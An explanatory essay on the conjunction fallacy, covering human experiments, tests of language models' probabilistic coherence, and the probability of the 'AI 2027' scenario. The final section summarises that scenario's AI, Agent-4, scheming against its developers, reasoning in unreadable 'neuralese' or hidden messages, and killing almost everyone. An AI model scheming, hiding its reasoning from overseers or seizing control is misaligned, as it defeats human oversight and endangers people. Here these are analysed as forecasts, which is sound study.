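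Tversky and Kahneman attribute some of these errors to causal links rather than resemblance. In one problem, participants knew only that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age was attached to a different man, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of the effect given the cause, which is easier to judge, and do not reduce it enough to get the probability of both. A motive can have a similar effect. In another problem, 23% of participants ranked the possibility that a suspect had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the first possibility added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

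Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi offer an explanation based on inductive confirmation, which is how much evidence raises the probability of a claim. In one of their problems, someone has a degree in violin performance. This makes it much more probable that she gives music lessons, but hardly changes the probability that she owns an umbrella, which was already high. Their account predicts that people will be more likely to overestimate the probability of "is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" than of "is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella", even though she is less likely to give music lessons than to own an umbrella.

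Their account makes the error easier to understand, because evidence can support a conjunction more than one of its parts. Suppose the sketch halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller, from 0.02 to 0.01, but raises the probability that she is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, from 0.1 to 0.6. The probability that she is both then triples, from 0.002 to 0.006. Someone who prefers the longer statement is right that the sketch supports it, but it is still less probable than the shorter one, at 0.006 compared with 0.01.

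Fintan Costello and Paul Watts suggest that people follow the probability rules but make random mistakes. In their model, a person recalls similar cases and counts how many fit a description, misreading each case with probability d. If the true proportion is p, her average estimate is:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose 5% of the women she recalls are bank tellers, 4% are feminist bank tellers, and d is 0.1. Her estimates will average 14% and 13.2%. If she recalls only 20 women, chance will often make the second estimate higher than the first. Without further assumptions, this happens less than half the time, so it cannot explain an error rate of 85%. Costello and Watts therefore allow more noise for conjunctions, which take more steps to judge. With d at 0.15 for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 17.8%, above the 14% for bank tellers.

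The noise model explains some results that look like evidence for other accounts. Most men who have had heart attacks are over 55, so "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55" is nearly as probable as "Mr F. has had a heart attack", and a little noise can make people judge the conjunction more probable. If the conjunction instead says that Mr G. is over 55, it is less probable, so noise should cause this error less often, which matches the result. The experiment therefore does not establish that a causal story misleads people.

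Tversky and Kahneman doubted in 1983 that coherent beliefs disturbed by mistakes could produce errors on this scale. They also argued against a simple averaging model, in which people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its two parts. In a problem about a runner, 48% of 96 students ranked a conjunction above *both* its parts, and an average cannot be higher than both numbers being averaged. The other explanations are compatible with one another, and different ones may apply to different problems.

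### Misreading the question

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many participants give a sensible answer to a different question. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or credible. People also expect a speaker to tell them only what is relevant. Linda's biography would be irrelevant if the task were to apply the conjunction rule, so participants choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the biography relevant.

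To test how people understand the word "probability", Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain it to someone who was not a native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 15 of the 18 students had broken the conjunction rule. In another experiment, students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the biography a use before the probability question, and the error rate fell from 88% to 59%. When asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, none of 20 participants made the error in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. When asked instead for the probability that one of the 200 women, picked at random, fitted each description, 16 of 24 participants made the error.

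Hertwig also questioned whether people take "and" to mean that both descriptions apply, since "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both. In 1997 he asked three groups of 30 students how many of 1,000 women like Linda would fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but the error disappeared with the clearer wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which the average was 125.

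Bets can test the same judgment without using the word "probable". When 60 students were asked which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the longer one. That is well below the 85% who chose it when asked which was more probable, which suggests that wording accounts for part of the error, but it is still a majority.

Tversky and Kahneman also used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Participants chose a sequence and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that some students may have thought that only the number of each colour mattered. In that case the longer sequence would be the better bet, because two greens in six rolls have a probability of 0.082 and one green in five rolls has a probability of 0.041.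 This reply does not apply to the bets about Linda. Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson also checked how participants understood "and". They found that people who took it to mean "both" still made the error.

Hertwig and Kahneman eventually ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*). They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig predicted that the clearer phrase "and are" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not. The experiments differed in how many unrelated descriptions participants also judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test online with 1,032 people in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*.

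| Experiment | Unrelated descriptions | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction held only in the second experiment. Kahneman suspected that participants judged the description more analytically there because they saw it alone. But participants in the 2021 replication also saw it alone, and under either wording they estimated nearly twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers. The replication was much larger than any of the 2001 experiments, and it counts against both Hertwig's claim about "and" and Kahneman's explanation.

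The error did not appear for James, a rebellious former student also included in the replication. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were "Republicans and artists". An added detail does not always make a description seem more probable. One possible reason is that "artist" fitted James less well than "feminist" fitted Linda. Participants thought 36 of 100 people like James were artists, compared with 58 of 100 people like Linda who were feminists.

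*The conjunction fallacy in rats* (González, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) provides weak evidence about the human conjunction fallacy. Evidence from animals might rule out a purely verbal explanation, since rats cannot misread a question. The researchers taught rats that a sound led to food only when a light was on. When the researchers covered the bulb, the rats responded to the sound as if the light were probably on. But "sound with light" is not a special case of "sound without light", so either can be more probable without breaking the conjunction rule.

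### Overestimating without breaking the rule

People can judge a conjunction less probable than each of its parts and still greatly overestimate its probability. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in 1973 by offering participants two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw, or on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, although their joint probability is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is lower than the 0.5 probability of the single draw. Someone who thought the seven draws had a probability of 0.7 would obey the conjunction rule, since 0.7 is below 0.9, but their estimate would still be far too high.

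People seem to start from the high probability of each step and adjust it too little. The same habit leads them to underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. Participants preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the second bet had a 0.52 probability of winning. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios therefore lead people to overestimate the chance that a plan with many likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways.

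Replacing the marbles makes the draws independent, so multiplication gives the correct answer. Outside such experiments, an estimate above the product can be correct because the claims may tend to be true together, as with claims about the safety lead's five safeguards when they all run on one server.

### Unpacking an event into cases

Adding "caused by an earthquake" to "a flood" narrows the event, but people can also change their estimates when a longer description covers the same event. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, participants' estimates of the probability of death in the United States averaged 18% for cancer, 22% for a heart attack and 33% for another natural cause, a total of 73%. Other participants put the probability of death from any natural cause, which covers the same deaths, at 58%.

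Tversky and Koehler explained such results in 1994 with *support theory*, according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions and not directly to events. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A holds and not B is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a description means listing the cases it covers. This can bring forgotten cases to mind and make remembered ones more vivid, so the cases together usually have more support than the general description. If natural causes have 58 units of support and unnatural causes have 42, the judged probability of a natural death is 58%. If listing the natural causes raises their support by half, to 87, the judged probability rises to 87/(87 + 42), or 67%, without any new evidence about how people die.

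Random noise would also make the parts add up to more than the whole. In Costello and Watts's model, each estimate includes a term d, the error rate, so the three estimates for separate causes add up to 2d more than the single estimate for natural causes. An error rate of 7.5% would therefore give the observed gap of 15 points. But about nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, and noise of that size would only lower an estimate of 90% to 84%, so it can't explain why participants gave 58%.

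Both groups' estimates were too low, and the unpacked total was closer to the truth. Unpacking can therefore correct an estimate that overlooks real possibilities, but it can also inflate one, because people tend to assign some probability to each new case even when none is warranted. Unpacking only one side of a question will usually make that side seem more probable.

### What reduces the error

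The table gives the share of participants who made the error with and without various changes. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested the typicality question and the numbers out of 200, and Tversky and Kahneman tested the rest. In the heart-attack problem, participants estimate what percentage of men in a survey have had a heart attack, and what percentage have had one and are over 55.

| Change | Problem | Without | With |
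|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which statement to bet on | Linda | 85% | 56% |
| Add "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | Linda | 82% | 57% |
| Recruit graduate students with several statistics courses | Linda | 82% | 36% |
| First judge how typical Linda is of each group | Linda | 88% | 59% |
| Estimate numbers out of 200 women | Linda | 88% | 13% |
| First estimate the percentage of men over 55 | Heart attack | 65% | 31% |
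| Estimate numbers out of 100 men | Heart attack | 65% | 25% |
| Estimate numbers, including the number over 55 | Heart attack | 65% | 11% |

Asking for numbers of people had the largest effect. Not all of it came from thinking in frequencies, because the comparison for Linda also replaced a ranking with numerical estimates. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimated that switching from ranking to numerical estimates had an effect of about 30 percentage points. Statistics courses helped only when the question made the comparison obvious. The doctoral students who ranked all eight statements about Linda did little better than beginners.

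Paying people for correct answers reduces the error only slightly. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. If 15% would have answered correctly without payment, about 20% would with it. Larger payments did not have a larger effect. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that the error became less common when participants could consult one another.

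Every change in the table was tested on people who judged both the conjunction and its part. The 2001 experiments and the 2021 replication showed that asking for frequencies was much less effective when separate groups judged each description. Someone who reads a single detailed forecast is like a member of one of those groups, because she has no shorter version to compare it with. To use the most successful remedy, she would have to write down the bare outcome herself and imagine 100 situations like the present one. She would then estimate in how many of them the outcome occurs, and in how many it occurs in the way the forecast describes.

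## Do language models break the conjunction rule?

Companies now use language models to forecast events and to work out why other models failed. Both jobs involve comparing detailed accounts with simpler ones, and other software may act on the result before anyone reads it. Among early models, GPT-3 got the Linda problem wrong in the same way people do, and GPT-3.5 made similar errors.

Newer models usually do better, but how much better depends on the test, and a model can pass one test and fail another. Researchers can ask a model whether a claim or a conjunction that includes it is more probable, ask for the probability of each in separate prompts, or check whether many related forecasts are consistent with each other.

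### Choosing between a claim and a conjunction

Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe, reads a description and returns a probability for each answer on a list, rather than writing text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it two versions of a problem like Linda's. In both, one option was that a person has a certain occupation, and the other was that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. They collected 500 responses to each version and reversed the order of the options in half of them.

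Jev chose the correct option in all 500 responses to the original version and the wrong option in all 500 responses to the edited one. In the edited version, it gave the wrong option an average probability of more than 97%. The edit changed the wording but not the logical relation between the options, so the correct answer stayed the same. The paper doesn't include the edited text, so it doesn't show which change in wording mattered.

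The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, which differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev chose the wrong option in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. In two others, reversing the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Repeating a scenario 500 times gives little information about other scenarios, so this is closer to a test with 30 questions than one with 15,000. The 54% also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to write, and it doesn't measure how often Jev makes this error in ordinary use.

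### What a memorised puzzle can show

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the answer without learning the rule. A correct answer to the original is therefore very weak evidence that the model can apply the rule to other problems. Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results do not prove that Jev memorised the original. The edited description might, for example, have fitted the activist group better.

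Bowen Jiang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that changing names and other details in conjunction problems affected models' accuracy, even though the logic stayed the same.

Memorising a puzzle can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model gives the textbook answer to a changed problem where it no longer applies. In 2025, Alan Malek and colleagues tested this with "unpuzzles", which are famous logic and mathematics puzzles altered so that the answer is obvious. For example, a river-crossing puzzle becomes trivial if the boat has room for everyone. Models that solved the originals often failed the easy versions, and many of their mistakes looked like attempts to solve the original puzzle.

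The same could happen with the conjunction rule. Suppose we ask whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist who votes regularly. A model that has learned to pick the shorter statement will answer "bank teller". But a feminist who votes need not be a bank teller, so the conjunction rule does not apply, and the longer statement is much more probable.

A good test would therefore mix unfamiliar problems where the rule applies with familiar-looking ones where it doesn't. A model can do well on both only if its answers depend on whether one option is a special case of the other.

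### From two probable claims to both

A model can also go wrong by inferring "probably A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B". This inference is invalid because two claims can each be probable but improbable together. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on it using yes-or-no questions, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible.

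In one wording, two people will each probably be at a party, and the question is whether it follows that both will probably be there. In another, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. The researchers also tested the valid inferences from "probably A and B" to "probably A" and to "probably B". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and the average for all 29.

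| Model | Rejects invalid inference, two people | Rejects invalid inference, one person | Accepts "probably A" | Accepts "probably B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 100 | 82 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95 | 94 | 23 | 66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 4 | 90 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 27 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of 29 models | 52 | 39 | 85 | 89 |

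The valid inferences are needed as a control, because a model that always answers "no" would reject every invalid one. GPT-5.4-mini's results in the first two columns look excellent, but it also rejected most of the valid inferences to "probably A". DeepSeek-R1 32B answers "yes" to nearly everything.

Hasan and colleagues treat the lower scores for the one-person wording as sensitivity to irrelevant changes. I doubt the change is irrelevant. If the presentation takes place at the event, the person cannot give it without attending, so the probability of both equals the probability of the presentation, which is probable according to the prompt. "Yes" would then be correct, and might reflect the dependence between the two claims rather than a failure to account for it. The two-person wording is a cleaner test, and on average the models rejected the invalid inference only about half the time.

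### Giving numbers in separate prompts

A model that gives probabilities in response to separate prompts has no information linking the questions. The experiments in which separate groups of people judged each description were similar, but here the same model answers both questions, so any conflict is between its own answers.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran such a test on five models, with 50 items in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never gave a conjunction a higher probability than its part. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. Three of the models also took the test in ten languages:

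| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average over ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 5% (Japanese) | 0.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 5% (Korean, Chinese, Arabic, French) | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 15% (Chinese) | 8.5% |

These percentages probably come from few comparisons. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, and the paper describes the test in each language as ten sets, so a single violation may raise a rate by five percentage points. The differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

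Obeying the conjunction rule did not make the models coherent in other ways. The researchers also asked, in separate prompts, for the probability that a plan would succeed and the probability that it would fail. For 14 of the 16 models in this test, the two probabilities added up to more than 100% on average, with a highest average of 116.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no conjunction violations in English, averaged 92.3%. When the researchers added evidence that should have moved a probability steadily in one direction, the five models from the conjunction test moved it the wrong way in 28% to 33% of English cases.

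*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people on political questions. GPT-5 sometimes rated a conjunction above one of its parts, but never above both, which some of the people did. GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation almost always added up to 1. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives the violation rates in that comparison as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for the people.

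Jhang also tested whether models do better when they give related probabilities together. One of the 20 character sketches describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher. A model estimates the probability that he is a long-haul truck driver, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is. It gives the four numbers either in separate calls or in a single answer.

Giving GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings a conjunction and its parts in one call, rather than in separate calls, lowered the conjunction's probability relative to that of its less likely part by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average. The effect is smaller than the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest of interest. For Sonnet 5.5 and the higher Flash setting, the conjunction was already rated less likely than its less likely part on average in separate calls,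 which is consistent with the rule. However, averages can hide individual violations, and the experiment does not show whether the improvement came from seeing the related statements or from answering in one call. Asking for five weighted estimates of each probability, instead of one, had no confirmed effect on the conjunction results.

### Turning a broken rule into a sure loss

When forecasts conflict, a consistency check can show that at least one is wrong before the outcome is known. One measure of the conflict is how much money a trader could win for certain from someone who bet at the forecast probabilities.

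Suppose a forecasting model gives a probability of 20% to "the company will delay its next product" and 30% to "the company will suffer a security breach and delay its next product". An investment fund uses these figures as fair prices. A trader sells the fund a ticket for £30 that pays £100 if there is a breach and a delay. He then buys a ticket from the fund for £20 that pays £100 if there is a delay. The fund is now £10 down, and it can't recover the money:

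| What happens | Fund collects | Fund pays out | Fund's final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach and delay | £100 | £100 | −£10 |
| Delay without a breach | £0 | £100 | −£110 |
| No delay | £0 | £0 | −£10 |

The fund loses at least £10 on £100 tickets because the conjunction's forecast probability is ten percentage points higher than its part's. The check does not show which forecast is wrong.

A joint probability that is too low can also produce a sure loss. Suppose a model gives two claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 but gives their conjunction only 0.6. This obeys the conjunction rule but falls below the Fréchet lower bound of 0.7. A trader could sell the fund £100 tickets on the two claims for £90 and £80, and buy a £100 ticket on the conjunction for £60. He would take in £110 and owe at most £100 after collecting on his own ticket, so he would gain at least £10. A test that looks only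 for conjunctions rated above their parts would miss this error.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probabilities broke several rules of this kind, though larger models broke them less. In the same year, Daniel Paleka and colleagues automated consistency checks for forecasting models, measuring inconsistency partly by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by exploiting it. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would pass a check that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.

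*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applied similar checks to two newer models, Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Both models classified 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. The researchers asked them whether each label applied, whether it did not, whether one of the other two did, and which of the three was correct.

The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. At those prices, someone who bought a ticket on each label, with the ticket for the correct label paying £1, would spend £1.14 and collect £1. They would lose 14p, just as Mary lost money on her three horses.

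Qwen's probabilities were off by an average of 0.122 when it wrote them out as numbers and 0.293 when the researchers used the probability that its answer would begin with "yes". With the second method, Qwen also rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues describe an earlier audit, Jevify, which covered 4,749 groups of related questions and found a sure loss of 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models without special training.

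### Misjudging dependence without breaking a rule

A model can obey every rule above and still badly misjudge how events depend on one another. Suppose it gives a 0.5 probability that one AI company will delay its next release, and the same for a rival. Any probability from 0 to 0.5 that both will be late is then consistent. If a chip shortage would hold up both companies, 0.45 might be reasonable. If there are enough chips for only one of them, and the company that gets them will finish on time, 0.05 might be better. A model that multiplied the two probabilities and answered 0.25 in both cases would pass every consistency check.

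None of these experiments measures how often models make this mistake in realistic forecasts. Jhang wrote 15 pairs of events, of which five tend to happen together, five are independent and five tend to exclude each other. But the preregistered hypotheses about conjunctions concern the character sketches, and the measures detect broken rules rather than poor estimates of dependence. Li and colleagues used labels that exclude one another by definition, so a model has no dependence to estimate.

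Researchers could test a model's joint forecasts by collecting them for many pairs of events and checking how often both events happened. They would need to analyse pairs with different kinds of dependence separately. If half the pairs had a true joint probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.05, both events would happen in about 25% of pairs. A model that always answered 0.25 would look calibrated, even though its forecast was wrong for every pair.

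## How probable is a detailed AI scenario?

A scenario is a story about how the future might go. It comes true as written only if everything in it happens, so its probability is the joint probability of all its events. A scenario with dozens of dated events will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and writers of scenarios usually know this. They may still want readers to believe a more general claim that the scenario illustrates, which can be far more probable than the scenario itself.

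*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI surpasses people at every cognitive task. Late in 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its AI is working against it, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and people survive.

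### Eight claims from one story

*AI 2027* calls OpenBrain's successive models Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The table lists eight claims from the race ending, along with the earlier claims each mainly depends on.

| | Claim | Date in the story | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster | Early 2026 | |
| 2 | China steals the weights of Agent-2 (the learned numbers that make up the model) | February 2027 | 1 |
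| 3 | Models start to reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read | March 2027 | 1 |
| 4 | An AI does any coding task as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Agent-4 has goals that conflict with OpenBrain's, and schemes to achieve them | September 2027 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | A committee of company and government representatives decides to carry on | Late 2027 | 2, 5 |
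| 7 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 4, 6 |
| 8 | AI kills almost everyone | 2030 | 5, 6, 7 |

The claims about capabilities form a chain. The scenario's dates for the later milestones come from estimates of how long people would need to get from one to the next without AI, shortened according to how much AI is expected to speed up the work. If AI helps less than expected, all the later dates slip.

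The theft matters because it helps China's leading company stay only two months behind, and that small gap is the main argument for carrying on when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4. Neuralese matters because it hides what the models are thinking. According to AI 2027, if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

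They also describe substitutes for neuralese. Models might reason in an efficient artificial language, or learn to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking English. The later events therefore require only that people can't follow the AI's reasoning, which is more probable than neuralese arriving by March 2027. A commenter on the forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), apparently one of the scenario's authors, explains that the date came from friends at AI companies, who generally thought the technique was a few years away. The commenter was not confident that it would arrive in 2027 specifically.

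### What the authors say about its probability

*AI 2027* opens by calling its scenario its authors' best guess and only "one of many possible futures". They wrote a single concrete path because they found most claims about the future too vague. Working through the details made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and precise predictions let others check later who was right. They compare the exercise to US military war games about Taiwan.

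Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed its probability in a podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the most important points, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving the AI's specific goals a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", so the exact story can be no more probable than that.

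The year in the title is also easy to misread. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a probability of 15%, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2030. The authors also thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

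Choosing the most likely event at every step would have produced an atypical future. Lifland gave Filan the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will describe three years in which it never happens. That history has a probability of 0.33, far higher than any other single history, such as one in which the event happens only in the tenth month (0.01). But the probability that the event happens at least once is 0.67. A realistic story therefore has to include some unlikely events. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few, although each one they added would have been easy for critics to attack.

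The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

### The exact path, a tolerance and the outcome

Suppose a scenario contains eight independent developments, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability that all eight occur is 0.8⁸, or 0.17. To find the probability that at least six occur, we add the cases with no failures, one failure and two failures:

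0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 28 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2² = 0.80

(There are 8 ways to choose one failure and 28 ways to choose two.) So the scenario will probably be wrong somewhere, but it will probably also be mostly right.

People who argue about a scenario can mean any of four claims. The last column applies the worked example to each, assuming the outcome is certain if all eight developments occur and has a probability of 0.3 otherwise.

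| Claim | For *AI 2027* | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact path | Everything happens as described, on the stated dates | 0.17 |
| The path within a tolerance | Most of the main events happen in roughly that order, perhaps a few years late | 0.80 |
| The central claim | Once AI can do all the coding in AI research, it surpasses people at everything within about a year | 0.80 |
| The outcome by any path | AI takes control from people, whatever the date or the cause | 0.42 |

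If a critic shows that China will probably not steal Agent-2, the exact path becomes less probable, but the probability of the outcome changes little, because AI could take control without a theft. Supporters can point out that the story got companies' revenues right, which is some evidence for the path within a tolerance and much weaker evidence for the outcome.

A tolerance is useful only if it is set in advance. Counting the scenario as a success when at least four of the eight developments occur would raise the probability to 0.99, but it would also count futures that look nothing like the story. Some developments also matter more than others. The story would be a different one if Agent-4 shared its makers' goals, even if the other seven claims in the first table came true. In the worked example, requiring one particular development to be among the six or more that occur lowers the probability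 from 0.80 to 0.68.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and finds most of the qualitative predictions on pace. Some of the results were:

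| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is an average speed, not the share of predictions that came true or the chance that the scenario will come true. The figure also depends on how the graders group the predictions. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and they did not want one subject to count for so much. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

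They then used the result to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence on companies' revenues and on how much AI speeds up their research to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the project's expected dates became slightly earlier. According to the title of the project's next update, dated November 2026, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "After All".

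A forecaster's accuracy on separate predictions does not measure the probability of a whole scenario. Suppose she writes 100 scenarios, each with eight developments that each have a probability of 0.8. About 80% of her predictions should come true. If the developments are independent, about 17 of the scenarios should come true in full. If the eight developments in a scenario always occur or fail together, about 80 should. If at least one development fails in every scenario, no scenario will come true in full. Her score on the separate predictions would be about 80% in all three cases.

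*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that nearly all of the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, but it noted that these were the simplest to verify. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment in the same way. The race ending depends on those claims.

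### Why the predictions stand or fall together

Many of the claims in the scenario depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose that progress is fast with probability 0.75, in which case each of the eight developments has a probability of 0.95. Otherwise progress is slow and each has a probability of 0.35. Each development still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chances for the whole set change:

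| | Independent | Common speed |
|---|---|---|
| All eight occur | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| At least six occur | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Three or fewer occur | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The common cause makes complete success three times as likely and near-total failure much more likely. It hardly changes the scenario's chance of being mostly right.

As with the safety lead's safeguards, early successes raise the probability of later ones. If the first three developments occur, the probability that the other five will all follow rises from 0.58 to 0.76. If the developments were independent, it would stay at 0.33. The authors adjust all the later dates by a single figure, which assumes a common speed.

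The sceptics' predictions have a common cause too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year, nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Fast progress could make both predictions wrong.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers some evidence that forecasters link these questions. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. Epoch points out that the two predictions don't have to go together. Someone can expect rapid gains on the tests and still expect human-level AI to take decades if she thinks the tests reveal little about what AI can do outside them. She would treat high scores in 2025 as only weak evidence for the rest of the scenario.

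The grading suggests that a single speed of progress is too simple a description. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, while SWE-bench scores rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research was inaccurate for a different reason. According to the AI Futures Project, its starting figure for early 2025 was too high because it was published before a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools slowed programmers down. The speed of progress also has no obvious bearing on which goals an AI ends up with, so good forecasts of revenue and test scores add little support to the claim that Agent-4 will scheme.

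### Three criticisms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI, complained that AI 2027 lacks probabilities for its chain of events. AI 2027 includes forecasts of when AI would reach each milestone and a separate study of the goals AI might have. But calculating the probability of the whole path also requires conditional probabilities, such as how likely the committee is to carry on given that China has stolen Agent-2. Marcus is right that these would help. They would probably show that the exact path is very improbable, which AI 2027 already accepts, but not how probable the same outcome is by other paths.

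Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised how the story combines its assumptions. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the critique in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* to add comments. Buterin argues that AI becomes enormously more capable in the story while everyone else's defences stay much the same. An AI that could design a devastating biological weapon could also help people detect infections, clean the air and secure their computers.

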